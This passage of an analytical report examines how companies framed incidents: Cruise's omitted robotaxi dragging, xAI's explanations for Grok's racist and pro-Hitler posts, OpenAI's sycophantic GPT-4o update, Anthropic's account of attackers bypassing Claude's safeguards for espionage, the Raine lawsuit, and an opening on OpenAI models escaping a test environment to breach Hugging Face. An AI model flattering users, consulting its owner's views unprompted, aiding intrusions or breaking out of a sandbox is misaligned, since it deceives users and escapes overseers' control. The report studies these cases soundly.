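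News outlets and Cruise then framed Quinn Emanuel's report in different ways. SiliconANGLE's *No intentional deception found in Cruise’s handling of October accident* (2024) led with the finding that helped the company, while Welch (2024), in *GM admits to ‘numerous’ failings in Cruise robotaxi debacle*, led with the criticism. The report supports both headlines. Luu read five news stories about the report and suspected that four came from writers who had not read it. Cruise's own announcement again introduced the crash with the hit-and-run driver, but this time it also described the dragging.

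### The price of the crash and the price of the omission

| Date | Consequence | What it was for |
|---|---|---|
| 24 October 2023 | The DMV suspends Cruise's driverless permits | Both |
| November 2023 | Cruise recalls 950 cars to change their software | The crash |
| Reported by June 2024 | Cruise pays the pedestrian $8 million, according to SFist | The crash |
| 20 June 2024 | The CPUC approves a $112,500 penalty | The omission |
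| 26 September 2024 | NHTSA imposes a $1.5 million penalty | The omission |
| November 2024 | Cruise agrees to a $500,000 criminal fine and a three-year deferred prosecution agreement | The omission |

The three government penalties total $2,112,500, all of it for what Cruise failed to say. The CPUC based its penalty on the number of days Cruise withheld information, not on the woman's injuries. Claims Journal (2024) reported that Cruise paid the maximum of $7,500 a day for 15 days.

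The suspension did far more damage than the fines, but it is harder to separate how much was due to the crash and how much to the omission. The DMV said it acted both because the car's behaviour raised doubts about whether Cruise's driverless vehicles could respond safely to incidents involving pedestrians, and because Cruise's omission had made it harder to judge how safe the vehicles were. The first reason might have been enough, so a full account on 3 October would not necessarily have saved the permits. But the DMV had been discussing an expansion of Cruise's fleet that month, and its officials became openly angry once they believed Cruise had misled them. An official from the highway patrol, which had joined the briefing, said they felt "punked". The omission probably made the suspension more likely and harder to reverse.

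Cruise stopped driverless service nationwide within days. In December 2023 it removed much of its senior leadership and cut 24% of its staff. A year later GM said it would stop funding the robotaxi business, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand. Both problems would have existed without the crash, though a year off the road probably made them worse.

The earlier model, in which a company stays silent when exposure seems unlikely, does not explain Cruise's silence. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging, and by the end of the first day several agencies had seen it or had the video. The model also assumes that one person weighs the consequences and decides. At Cruise, different teams briefed different agencies, some without having watched the full video. Meanwhile, the leadership concentrated on proving that the Nissan had hit the woman first, a focus Quinn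 Emanuel called "myopic". This framing was accurate, but it became so important to the company that even people who knew the other facts gave them little attention.

### A compulsory report in the company's own words

NHTSA's standing order leaves a company little room to argue that a serious crash doesn't count. The current version, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), applies if an automated system was engaged at any point from 30 seconds before the crash until its end. The company must then file a prompt report if, for example, somebody dies or goes to hospital, or any vehicle involved hits a pedestrian. This applies regardless of fault, and an unverified press story is enough to start the reporting period. The 2023 version also required Cruise to report its crash, however much the Nissan's driver was to blame.

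Companies can frame a crash through the report's narrative box, where they describe what happened in their own words. To limit this freedom, NHTSA's *Consent Order*, which settled the federal penalty, required Cruise to plan for "objective reporting" that describes the role or performance of its driving system. Cruise also reviewed its earlier reports and added such details to four of them, all about low-speed crashes without severe injuries. The October report was therefore not the only one that had said too little about the company's software.

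The 2023 version required a first report within one day and an update on the tenth day. Since 16 June 2025, companies have had five days to file the first report, and Mayer Brown (2025) notes that the separate ten-day report is no longer required. Companies must still send an update by the middle of the following month if they learn something materially new. Less serious crashes go into monthly reports, now generally only if the property damage is likely to exceed $1,000, though some crashes below that amount must still be reported.

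A longer deadline gives a company time to establish the facts, but also to polish the wording. Neither would have mattered much to Cruise, because its engineers understood the dragging about six hours after the crash and its ten-day report still left it out. A five-day deadline, however, would have fallen just after the *Forbes* article, when leaving out the dragging would have looked absurd. The threat of a penalty may do more than a longer deadline to make companies disclose everything. Failing to report fully or truthfully can now cost up to $27,874 per violation per day, to a maximum of about $139 million for a related series, so the $1.5 million that Cruise paid was a small fraction of what the law allows.

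The public may see less than NHTSA does, because a company can ask the regulator to treat parts of the narrative as confidential business information and leave them out of the public version. The other fields are more factual, but companies have made mistakes there too. NHTSA found that under earlier versions of the order, some companies had reported driver-assistance systems as automated driving systems, and vice versa. With driver assistance, a human is always supposed to be in charge, so the wrong entry can shift responsibility between the driver and the software before anyone reads the narrative.

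## Grok, 2025: offensive output explained as a technical fault

Cruise had to send the government a written account of its crash, but no comparable federal order covered chatbots in 2025. When Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI (since renamed SpaceXSI), promoted a racist conspiracy theory and later praised Hitler, xAI could decide how much to explain. Both times it blamed a change to the instructions and code around the model. Grok's posts were already public on the social network X, so xAI could have hidden only their causes.

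### An unauthorised change in May

On 14 May 2025, Grok began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into replies on unrelated subjects. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) describes one such reply to a baseball podcast's account, which had asked about a player's statistics. Journalists quickly linked the replies to Musk, who was born in South Africa and, as SpaceDaily noted, had accused its leaders of "openly pushing for genocide of white people".

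xAI posted its explanation the following evening. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, it wrote, "an unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt had directed the chatbot to give "a specific response on a political topic", according to Gizmodo's *Elon Musk's xAI Says Unauthorized Modification Made Grok Spout White Genocide*. A system prompt is a set of written instructions that a company adds to every conversation before the user's message. Changing it requires no retraining, and one new sentence can affect millions of replies. The explanation was therefore plausible, and the behaviour stopped within hours.

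xAI also admitted that someone had circumvented its review of prompt changes, as Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reported. It promised to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, to set up a round-the-clock monitoring team and to publish Grok's prompts. The prompts soon appeared on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. But xAI didn't identify who had made the change or, as Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* (2025) pointed out, what had happened to the staff involved.

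Calling the change "unauthorized" shifts blame from the company to an unnamed employee. Engadget called it a "rogue update", applying "rogue" to the employee's action rather than the AI's. xAI had used the same defence in February, when users found an instruction telling Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation, and a co-founder blamed an employee acting alone. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) noted the parallel. Two unapproved political edits in three months, one protecting Musk and the other repeating his views, suggest weak controls and perhaps employees eager to please the owner, but they do not show that Musk ordered either edit.

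### Four explanations in July

On 4 July, Musk announced that xAI had "improved @Grok significantly". Over the holiday weekend, the company added a line telling Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". On 8 July, Grok praised Hitler, repeated antisemitic tropes and called itself "MechaHitler", after a video game villain. xAI removed the line the same day, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025).

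xAI and Musk then gave several explanations.

| Date | Explanation | What it blames |
|---|---|---|
| 8 July | xAI trains for "truth-seeking" and can use reports from X users to "update the model" | The model, by implication |
| 9 July | Musk writes that Grok was "too compliant to user prompts" and too easy to manipulate | Users, and a model that obeyed them |
| 12 July | An update to "a code path upstream of the @grok bot" | Old code |
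| Later in July | Grok 4, a newer model, searched the web for its own surname and found the "MechaHitler" meme | Web search |

The first three concern the posts of 8 July, and the last a recurrence in a different model. They can be reconciled, since old code could have made the model too compliant. But the first statement, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts* (2025), referred to updating the model, while the apology of 12 July called the cause "independent of the underlying language model". xAI had released Grok 4 on 9 July, so it had a commercial reason to prefer an explanation that placed the fault outside its models, whether or not that influenced the wording.

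The apology was the most informative of the four. KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) quotes xAI as saying that the update had been active for 16 hours. The update had revived old instructions telling Grok to be "maximally based" (slang for saying what one thinks regardless of who objects), not to fear offending politically correct people, and to match the tone and language of X users. These instructions encouraged the model to reply to extremist posts in kind. xAI said it had removed the code and promised to publish the bot's new prompt. It also called the episode an isolated incident, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* (2025).

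xAI posted the apology from Grok's own account, and KOST 103.5's headline duly presented the chatbot as the one apologising.

### Fault, rogue chatbot or design choice

The timing supports xAI's fault explanation. The worst posts came on 8 July, days after the "politically incorrect" line first appeared, which fits a 16-hour update better than the line alone. xAI restored the line on 15 July, and no outburst on the same scale appears to have followed. But xAI made several changes on 8 July, and Grok had stopped giving text replies by that evening, so outsiders can't tell which change, if any, fixed the problem.

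In both episodes, people at xAI had written instructions that pushed the model towards the offensive output. There is little evidence that the chatbot went rogue, even though "MechaHitler" sounds like an AI announcing its true identity. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that language models don't precisely understand their prompts and are "still just doing the statistical trick of predicting the next word". In May, Grok told one user that its "creators at xAI" had instructed it to raise the subject. A chatbot's account of its own workings is poor evidence, but xAI confirmed that an instruction existed.

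A less notorious problem was closer to misalignment. Users noticed that Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering political questions, though nobody appears to have told it to. xAI said Grok 4 had concluded that an AI has no views of its own, so it searched for statements by Musk or the company.

The third reading, that the output was a foreseeable result of design choices, has the most support for the July incident. Musk had complained that Grok was "parroting legacy media", and xAI rewrote Grok's instructions to make it less cautious. Thompson and colleagues at the *New York Times* analysed thousands of answers and reported in September 2025 that xAI's changes had made Grok more conservative on many issues, often soon after Musk had objected to a reply. Hall was not surprised by the toxic posts, because companies initially train such models on unfiltered internet text.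 In *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, Czopek (2025) judged that Grok's training, its instructions and the material it draws on had all probably contributed.

xAI presumably did not want its product to praise Hitler, so this is an argument for negligence and not for intent. A company that tells such a model to be provocative and to copy the tone of strangers on X should expect some of the results to be vile, and test for them. The old code is compatible with this reading, since somebody at xAI wrote those instructions and somebody left them where an update could revive them. The argument is weaker for May. If an employee really acted without permission, the company's failing was poor control over who could edit the prompt.

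xAI's own transparency helped its critics. Because it had published Grok's prompts after the May episode, reporters could find the "politically incorrect" line in July and ask about it. Publication had limits, however. If the apology was accurate, the most harmful instructions came from old code, and someone who read only the published prompt could have missed them.

### What governments did

Turkey acted first, when an Ankara court blocked access to some of Grok's posts on 9 July. The authorities said the posts insulted President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, the republic's founder Mustafa Kemal Atatürk and religious values, according to Reuters' *Turkey blocks X's Grok content for alleged insults to Erdogan, religious values* (2025). Prosecutors opened an investigation. Bianet's *Turkish court orders access ban on Grok over 'national security' concerns* reported that 50 posts were blocked and that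 a later order covered Grok's whole account, though X had not carried it out at the time. The later order did not cover the chatbot built into X. The Turkish cases concerned what the posts said, so a technical explanation was largely irrelevant.

In Poland, Grok had called Prime Minister Donald Tusk a traitor and insulted him in more obscene terms. The digital minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, asked the European Commission to investigate under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the European Union's law on online platforms, and raised the possibility of banning X. Opponents of regulation used the technical-fault framing in response. The European Conservative's *EU Commission Wants To Have a Word with Musk Over ‘Antisemitic’ AI* (2025) complained that a "half-day malfunction" was driving a push to censor or ban the platform. The incident would have been harder to dismiss if it had been described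 as part of six months of trouble with Grok's instructions.

The Commission called xAI's representatives to a technical meeting on 15 July (Kolodny, *Musk’s xAI faces European scrutiny over Grok’s ‘horrific’ antisemitic posts*, 2025). On 19 September, it sent X formal questions about Grok, including some about the antisemitic posts, according to a Commission statement reprinted by IT-Online. X replied, and the Commission opened a formal investigation only on 26 January 2026, after users had used Grok to make sexualised images of women and children. When those images appeared, a Commission spokesman told reporters that it was "not the first time" and recalled the earlier questions about Holocaust material, according to The Record.

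The Commission is investigating whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its platform. Blaming a bug does not settle this, because the duty to assess risks applies before anything breaks. heise online's *Sexual deepfakes from Grok on X* (2026) explained that the Commission used platform law because it did not yet have direct powers over AI systems such as Grok. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, found that none of X's three annual risk reports had mentioned Grok, and cited internal documents suggesting that its safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. If this is right, it considerably strengthens the view that X was negligent.

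The case was still undecided in early December 2026, nearly 17 months after the Hitler posts. The DSA allows fines of up to 6% of a company's annual global revenue. The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, but for other breaches, including misleading blue checkmarks. X is challenging that fine in court with the US Justice Department's support, according to *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026).

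Congress passed no law in response to either episode, and the US federal government mattered mostly as a customer. A contract to give General Services Administration staff access to Grok fell through after the July posts. But *Twitter AI's Spree of Antisemitic Answers Provokes European Union Meeting* (Swindle, 2025) noted that the US military signed a deal with xAI in the same week that the Commission met the company. The deal was worth up to $200 million. By August 2026, Grok was available on the Pentagon's internal AI platform, and other federal agencies could buy it for 42 cents.

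### OpenAI and the flattering ChatGPT

OpenAI also had a fault to explain that spring, and revealed much more about it. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then a model used in ChatGPT, that made the chatbot excessively flattering. The update also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system prompt on 27 April to limit the damage and began withdrawing the update the next day.

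OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (2025), came out on 29 April and attributed the problem to too much weight on "short-term feedback". Willison (2025), in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, called the post "relatively thin" and said that several journalists were already looking into the story. Three days later, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explained how the problem arose and why the company had released the update anyway.

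During training, OpenAI scores a model's answers on several measures, called reward signals, and adjusts the model to produce more answers like the high-scoring ones. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main signal, which had limited flattery.

A hypothetical example shows how this could happen. Suppose an honest answer scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 5 and 9. If the main signal counts for 80% of the total, the honest answer scores higher overall, 7.4 to 5.8. If the two count equally, the flattering answer scores higher, 7 to 6.5, so training rewards flattery even though the main signal still scores the honest answer higher.

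OpenAI also disclosed its own part in the problem, which it could have presented as an unlucky combination of improvements. Some of its expert testers had thought the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI overruled them because automated tests looked good and a small group of users liked the update. It called this decision "the wrong call". It also disclosed that it had no release test for flattery, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. According to crisis communication theory, these details should have increased the blame, because they made an accidental crisis look more preventable. Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, was nevertheless "delighted", and compared OpenAI's post to a good postmortem, the report that engineers write after a service fails.

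OpenAI's disclosure of its testers' doubts is a better example of voluntary disclosure than anything in xAI's statements. Anyone could see that ChatGPT had started flattering users, but the public might never have learned that OpenAI's own staff had noticed something wrong. The comparison is a little unfair to xAI, since flattering users is much less embarrassing to explain than praising Hitler. OpenAI was also the only source for its account. It called its findings on the cause an "early assessment" and did not name the people who had approved the release.

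### From the trigger to the missed warning

xAI mostly identified what had triggered the output, while OpenAI also explained why its checks had not stopped the release. Speed does not explain this difference, since both companies acted quickly. xAI published its main explanations within two days in May and four in July, and OpenAI published its detailed post about five days after recognising the problem. OpenAI also committed itself to blocking future launches over problems such as deception or unreliability, even when user tests looked good. Outsiders can hold the company to that promise, but they would need evidence from inside to know whether it had kept it.

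Explaining an incident as a technical fault ends the inquiry when the company treats the repair as sufficient. xAI did better in its May statement, admitting that its review process had failed and promising to fix it. Less than eight weeks later, an update reinstated old instructions. Either xAI's reviewers approved that update or the new checks did not cover the code it changed, and xAI did not say which in its July apology.

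## Misuse as a warning and as a defence, 2025 and 2026

xAI's explanations for Grok put the cause inside the company, in old code or an employee's edit. The misuse frame puts it outside, with the user. Two frontier developers relied on that frame within a fortnight in late 2025. On 13 November, Anthropic announced that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude models in an espionage campaign. On 25 November, OpenAI told a California court that a 16-year-old who had died by suicide had misused ChatGPT.

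Anthropic volunteered its account, while OpenAI was answering a lawsuit.

### The espionage campaign

According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), its staff noticed suspicious activity in mid-September. They spent the next ten days tracing it, banning accounts, warning the organisations affected and working with the authorities. The attackers had got past Claude's safeguards and tried to break into about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. They succeeded in a small number of cases.

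Anthropic's boldest claim was that AI had acted largely on its own, doing an estimated 80–90% of the campaign's work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six critical points in each operation. It believed this was the first documented large-scale cyberattack without substantial human intervention.

The basis for the 80–90% figure is unclear. If people made half a dozen decisions while Claude made thousands of requests, a simple count of actions would put Claude's share above 99%, so Anthropic must have measured the work in some other way. People also chose the targets, which carries much of the responsibility even if it was a tiny part of the work.

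Anthropic acknowledged that Claude had sometimes invented login details or presented public information as secret, and called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. It also acknowledged that it could see only what the group did with Claude, though it thought the case "probably" reflected how other frontier models behave. The original post claimed that Claude made thousands of requests per second. A day after publication, Anthropic corrected this to thousands of requests in all, "often multiple per second". The original claim had overstated the rate by a factor of several hundred or more.

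The first sentence of Anthropic's full report describes the "sophisticated safety and security measures" the company has developed, and the second mentions criminals. Only Anthropic was in a position to write that opening. The report could also have opened truthfully with the much less flattering fact that the company's product helped spies break into several organisations.

### A warning that others could not check

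Security researchers complained most about missing evidence. Anthropic published no indicators of compromise, though reports of this kind usually list them. These are traces, such as internet addresses and file signatures, that other organisations can look for in their own systems. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, was among those who objected. Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, told Ars Technica that he did not believe attackers were getting results from these models that nobody else could get.

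Some critics also saw Anthropic's post as an advertisement. A model that can do most of a spy agency's hacking sounds impressive, and the post recommended AI to security teams and said Anthropic's investigators had used Claude extensively to analyse the evidence.

The suspicion is reasonable, but the evidence for it is mixed. An advertiser would be unlikely to mention that the product made up passwords. Anthropic may also have had ordinary reasons to hold back technical details, such as protecting the victims or a government investigation. But it said it was publishing to help others strengthen their defences, and they can do little with a warning that leaves out technical indicators.

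Other organisations repeated the account anyway. Anthropic had written that it *believed* this was the first case of its kind, but The Hacker News (2025), a security news site, reported that the campaign "marks the first time". MITRE was more careful about attribution in *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*, an entry in ATT&CK, its widely used catalogue of attackers' methods. Anthropic had "high confidence" that the group was Chinese and state-sponsored, whereas MITRE called it a "likely China nexus" actor. However, the entry's title could lead a hurried reader to think that Anthropic had run the campaign.

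In Congress, the report served as a warning about AI in general. Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, responded on X that AI would "destroy us" unless regulating it became a national priority. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, replied that Murphy was being "played" by people who wanted rules that would shut out open models. The House Homeland Security Committee asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to testify, and Logan Graham, who leads the company team that tests for dangerous capabilities, appeared at a hearing in December.

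Graham was invited as an expert on a threat. A company that had described the same break-ins as a failure of its safeguards might have received a more hostile invitation. Murphy's reaction also shows that a misuse report can cause the alarm normally associated with the rogue-AI frame, because people were frightened by how much the AI had done without help.

### Why companies publish misuse reports

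AI companies had published similar reports before Anthropic's. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, reviews AI companies' safety practices in its AI Safety Index. The winter 2025 edition, published that December, listed two earlier misuse reports from Anthropic that year and eight from OpenAI since February 2024. Google had also published one on attempts to misuse its Gemini models. These reports typically identify a group of scammers, hackers or propagandists, describe what they tried to do, and end with the company closing their accounts.

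In the earlier disclosure model, a misuse report can make *D*, the cost of disclosing, negative. Suppose a report does a company 10 units of harm through awkward questions and 15 units of good through credit with customers and governments (both figures are invented). *D* is then −5, and the company gains by publishing even if nobody else would have found out about the misuse.

The company gets credit because it appears as the defender that caught an intruder. Banned hackers rarely sue, and the victims are usually unnamed and may not know which AI product the attackers used. Publishing regularly also makes each report less newsworthy. None of this makes the reports insincere, since they can help other companies recognise an attacker, and a developer that watches for misuse deserves some credit. But readers learn only about the misuse that the company detected and chose to describe. Companies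 also seldom dwell on McGregor's point that such misuse is a security incident for the host.

The Future of Life Institute also looked for frameworks for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and entered "No information found" for all five. All except xAI, which was not a listed member, had agreed through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, but it was unclear how they used the agreement. None of those three categories obviously covers a chatbot that gives dangerous advice to a person in distress.

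The entry leaves open whether the companies had plans for responding to incidents. OpenAI told the institute that it had formal procedures for AI safety incidents, with on-call staff and thresholds for escalation, and cited its withdrawal of the flattering GPT-4o update as an example of a successful response. But such procedures don't necessarily commit a company to telling anyone about an incident.

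The contrast has narrowed since then. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest frontier developers to publish how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents, and to report those incidents to the state. In 2026, OpenAI also disclosed the Hugging Face breach, and Anthropic disclosed incidents from its own tests. But SB 53 covers catastrophic risk, so a chatbot's failure with one distressed teenager would not normally count as a critical safety incident.

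Misuse reporting has meanwhile grown. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a page in the German malware catalogue Malpedia, lists a later Anthropic report, "Countering misuse of AI: September 2026", with 37 of the labels Anthropic uses for the activity it tracks, compared with one for the espionage report. The increase could reflect more misuse, better detection or a greater willingness to publish, and the list gives no way to tell these apart.

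### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and later talked to it about suicide. He died in April 2025. In August his parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco.

One of their main claims is strict product liability, which makes a manufacturer liable for harm from a defective product even if it was careful. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), a law journal article, explains that the Raines call ChatGPT defective because it was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect. A strict liability claim is mostly about the product, unlike a negligence claim, which is about how the company behaved.

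The parents anticipated that OpenAI might blame a technical fault. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* quotes their complaint, which says the death "was not a glitch or unforeseen edge case" but the result of "deliberate design choices". They also allege that OpenAI's monitoring system flagged more than 200 of Adam's mentions of suicide. If a jury accepts this, OpenAI will find it hard to argue that it could not have foreseen the danger.

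In a petition filed with the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), lawyers in related cases list the features they consider defective, including a memory that stores intimate details from earlier chats, mannerisms that imitate human empathy, and flattery that affirms whatever the user feels. They argue that these features together encouraged users to depend on the chatbot.

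In its answer, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused the death. TechSpot quotes the company as attributing the harm, at least in part, to Adam's "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT. OpenAI said that its terms forbid users to seek advice about self-harm. It also said that ChatGPT had directed him to sources of help more than 100 times and that he had disguised his intentions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*.

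The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the filing "disturbing". He objected that OpenAI was faulting Adam for "engaging with ChatGPT in the very way it was programmed to act" (Carrier Management, 2025).

A company's answer to a lawsuit is a poor guide to what it thinks. A defendant that leaves out a defence may lose the right to use it later, so lawyers tend to include every defence they can, and five near-synonyms for misuse are typical of such filings. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI made this point more gently, offering the family its sympathy and saying that, as a defendant, it was required to respond to the allegations.

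In California, misuse defeats a product liability claim only if it was so unusual that the manufacturer could not reasonably have foreseen it, though a jury can reduce the damages if the user shares the fault. A term that forbids users to ask about self-harm weakens OpenAI's defence, because it is decent evidence that the company expected some users to ask. Both sides can cite the 100 referrals, as evidence either that the safeguards worked or that ChatGPT repeatedly detected signs of danger and continued the conversation.

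Anthropic had no such trouble with its misuse claim, because nobody argued that the spies were customers using Claude as intended. In Carro and Lagnado's bank experiments, participants put most of the blame on a user who ordered a crime. But a distressed teenager is a very different user, and a company that accuses one of misuse is blaming someone the public regards as the victim.

### Where the cases stand

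On 3 February 2026, a San Francisco judge coordinated the Raines' case with 11 others and paused them all until a trial judge was assigned. OpenAI supported the coordination, while the Raines and one other plaintiff opposed it. Coordination saves courts from deciding the same questions repeatedly, but it tends to delay the earliest case, which is often the one the public is following.

A separate federal case is proceeding over allegations that ChatGPT played a role in a man's killing of his mother and himself. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that the judge found the state cases would not resolve all of its claims.

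| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 2025 | Adam Raine's parents sue OpenAI and Altman |
| 25 November 2025 | OpenAI answers, citing misuse |
| 3 February 2026 | A California judge coordinates and pauses 12 cases |
| April 2026 | A federal judge refuses to pause a related case |
| June 2026 | Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI |
| September 2026 | A federal judge returns Florida's case to state court |
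| 14 October 2026 | Eight more states sue, as do four private plaintiffs |
| 23 October 2026 | Texas sues |

By October 2026 the coordinated proceeding was still growing. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that Tech Justice Law, the group behind the four new private suits, expected those suits to join the proceeding.

OpenAI has also denied responsibility for what its users do to others. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* describes its response to a woman who alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman in the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI argued that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack. That argument is easier to make when a user commits a crime against strangers, but it too will depend on what the chat logs contain.

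### The states' suits

Florida accused OpenAI of suppressing internal safety warnings and hiding serious risks, Fischer reports in *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman*. The state also called ChatGPT a defective product. According to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI*, this is the most consequential part of the suit, because a court ruling that ChatGPT is a product, rather than a platform or protected speech, would expose OpenAI to many more claims.

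Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia followed in October. They filed separately but shared lawyers and long passages of text. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims of safety. The states say OpenAI assured parents and other users that ChatGPT was safe when the chatbot was giving dangerous medical advice, encouraging delusions, and assisting or failing to discourage violence and suicide.

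Misuse is a weaker defence against this charge than against the Raines' claim. If a company told parents that a product was safe for children when it wasn't, a child's breach of the terms of use would not make that statement true. OpenAI has instead emphasised its protections, telling reporters that it had "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wanted policies that "apply to the entire AI industry", according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

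The states also combined two frames that might seem to conflict, using the models' rogue behaviour as evidence of the developer's negligence. The Associated Press' *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports that they accused the company of creating rogue models that hacked other companies and lied to users, and argued that this was foreseeable and that OpenAI had undermined safety for profit. Idaho went as far as alleging "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse" under a consumer-protection statute.

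Politics may explain part of the timing. All but Arizona's of the eight attorneys general are Republicans. When Texas sued nine days later, its attorney general, Ken Paxton, was running for the US Senate. Klibanoff (2026) noted in *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI* that Elon Musk, whose xAI competes with OpenAI, was backing the campaign. The politics are a reason to wait for the evidence before treating the number of suits as a measure of OpenAI's carelessness, though they don't make the allegations false.

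### What a defendant can safely say

The states' lawsuits were mainly about other issues, but they also included claims about rogue agents. The states supported those claims by citing admissions about the Hugging Face breach that OpenAI had published three months earlier, in July. Iowa added a separate count over the company's testing of autonomous agents.

American courts generally allow one side in a case to use the other side's statements against it. A sentence such as "our tests should have caught this" may seem honest to readers, but it also spares the plaintiff from having to prove that the tests fell short. Lawyers therefore prefer that a company express sympathy or, failing that, describe what happened without explaining why.

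Courts usually stop a plaintiff from using a later repair to prove negligence, because companies might otherwise avoid making repairs. But California's Supreme Court decided in 1974 that the state's version of this rule does not apply to strict product liability. OpenAI announced parental controls after the Raines sued, so the family's lawyers may be able to argue that the company could have offered the controls sooner. Courts have also often declined to extend the rule to the investigation that led to a repair, and outsiders would learn most from that investigation.

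The cost of speaking frankly rises with the number of cases. Suppose that one candid sentence raises a company's chance of losing a $10 million case by five percentage points. With a single case, the sentence has an expected cost of $500,000. With the 12 coordinated cases, it costs $6 million. (These figures are invented too, and ignore the chance that candour makes a jury more sympathetic.)

A company might now hesitate to publish a post like OpenAI's of May 2025 about the GPT-4o update, which admitted that staff had discussed the risk of flattery and that the company had no test for it. The first of the suits over ChatGPT and suicide came three months later. OpenAI released the update after Adam Raine's death, so the update cannot have contributed to it. But other plaintiffs list flattery among ChatGPT's defects, and the admission could be very useful to their lawyers.

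OpenAI's later statements about the lawsuits are much less informative. In *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), the company described court processes as "at times, opaque due to strict legal rules" and asked the public to reserve judgment. That is a fair request, since the first filings in any lawsuit are one-sided. OpenAI had also submitted Adam's chat transcripts under seal, citing privacy. By December 2025 his family, who had the strongest claim to privacy, had chosen to keep only part of them sealed. The AI Incident Database has stored one of OpenAI's statements about the lawsuits as a report, so a document written for litigation is now also source material for researchers.

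Litigation also forces companies to disclose information. In April 2026 a judge gave OpenAI days to hand over a man's chat logs to a woman who said he was stalking her, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. No voluntary report would have contained the logs, but they went to her lawyers, and material obtained in a lawsuit often stays confidential, particularly if the parties settle.

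There is no direct proof that lawsuits have made AI companies disclose less. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach while more than a dozen suits were pending, but Hugging Face had already made the intrusion public, so OpenAI probably could not have stayed silent for long. A better test would be whether OpenAI discloses a failure that only it knows about.

Policy experts disagree about whether formal reporting would increase the risk of litigation. In Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, warned that a federal incident database could invite lawsuits. Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society, the nonprofit proposing the database, argued that a well-designed one would reduce the risk. A company that has studied other companies' incidents and improved its product has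 documents to show that it acted reasonably.

Jeanmarie's argument works for a company that acted on what it learned. But if a company recorded a danger and released the product anyway, the same documents would be strong evidence for the plaintiff. Such a company therefore has good reason not to create these records, even though the public has good reason to want them. An AI law could bar plaintiffs from using a company's report as evidence, as CIRCIA does for cyber incidents. That would protect what a company tells the government but not what it posts on its website, so companies might be more open with officials without telling the public any more than they do now.

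## OpenAI and the Hugging Face breach, 2026

In July 2026, during a test of their hacking ability, OpenAI models left the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to attack another company, and OpenAI did not notice for eight days. Within two weeks, the two companies, reporters and critics had collectively used all four frames to explain the breach. OpenAI's explanation changed considerably between July and late August.

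### From an unknown attacker to a "warning shot"

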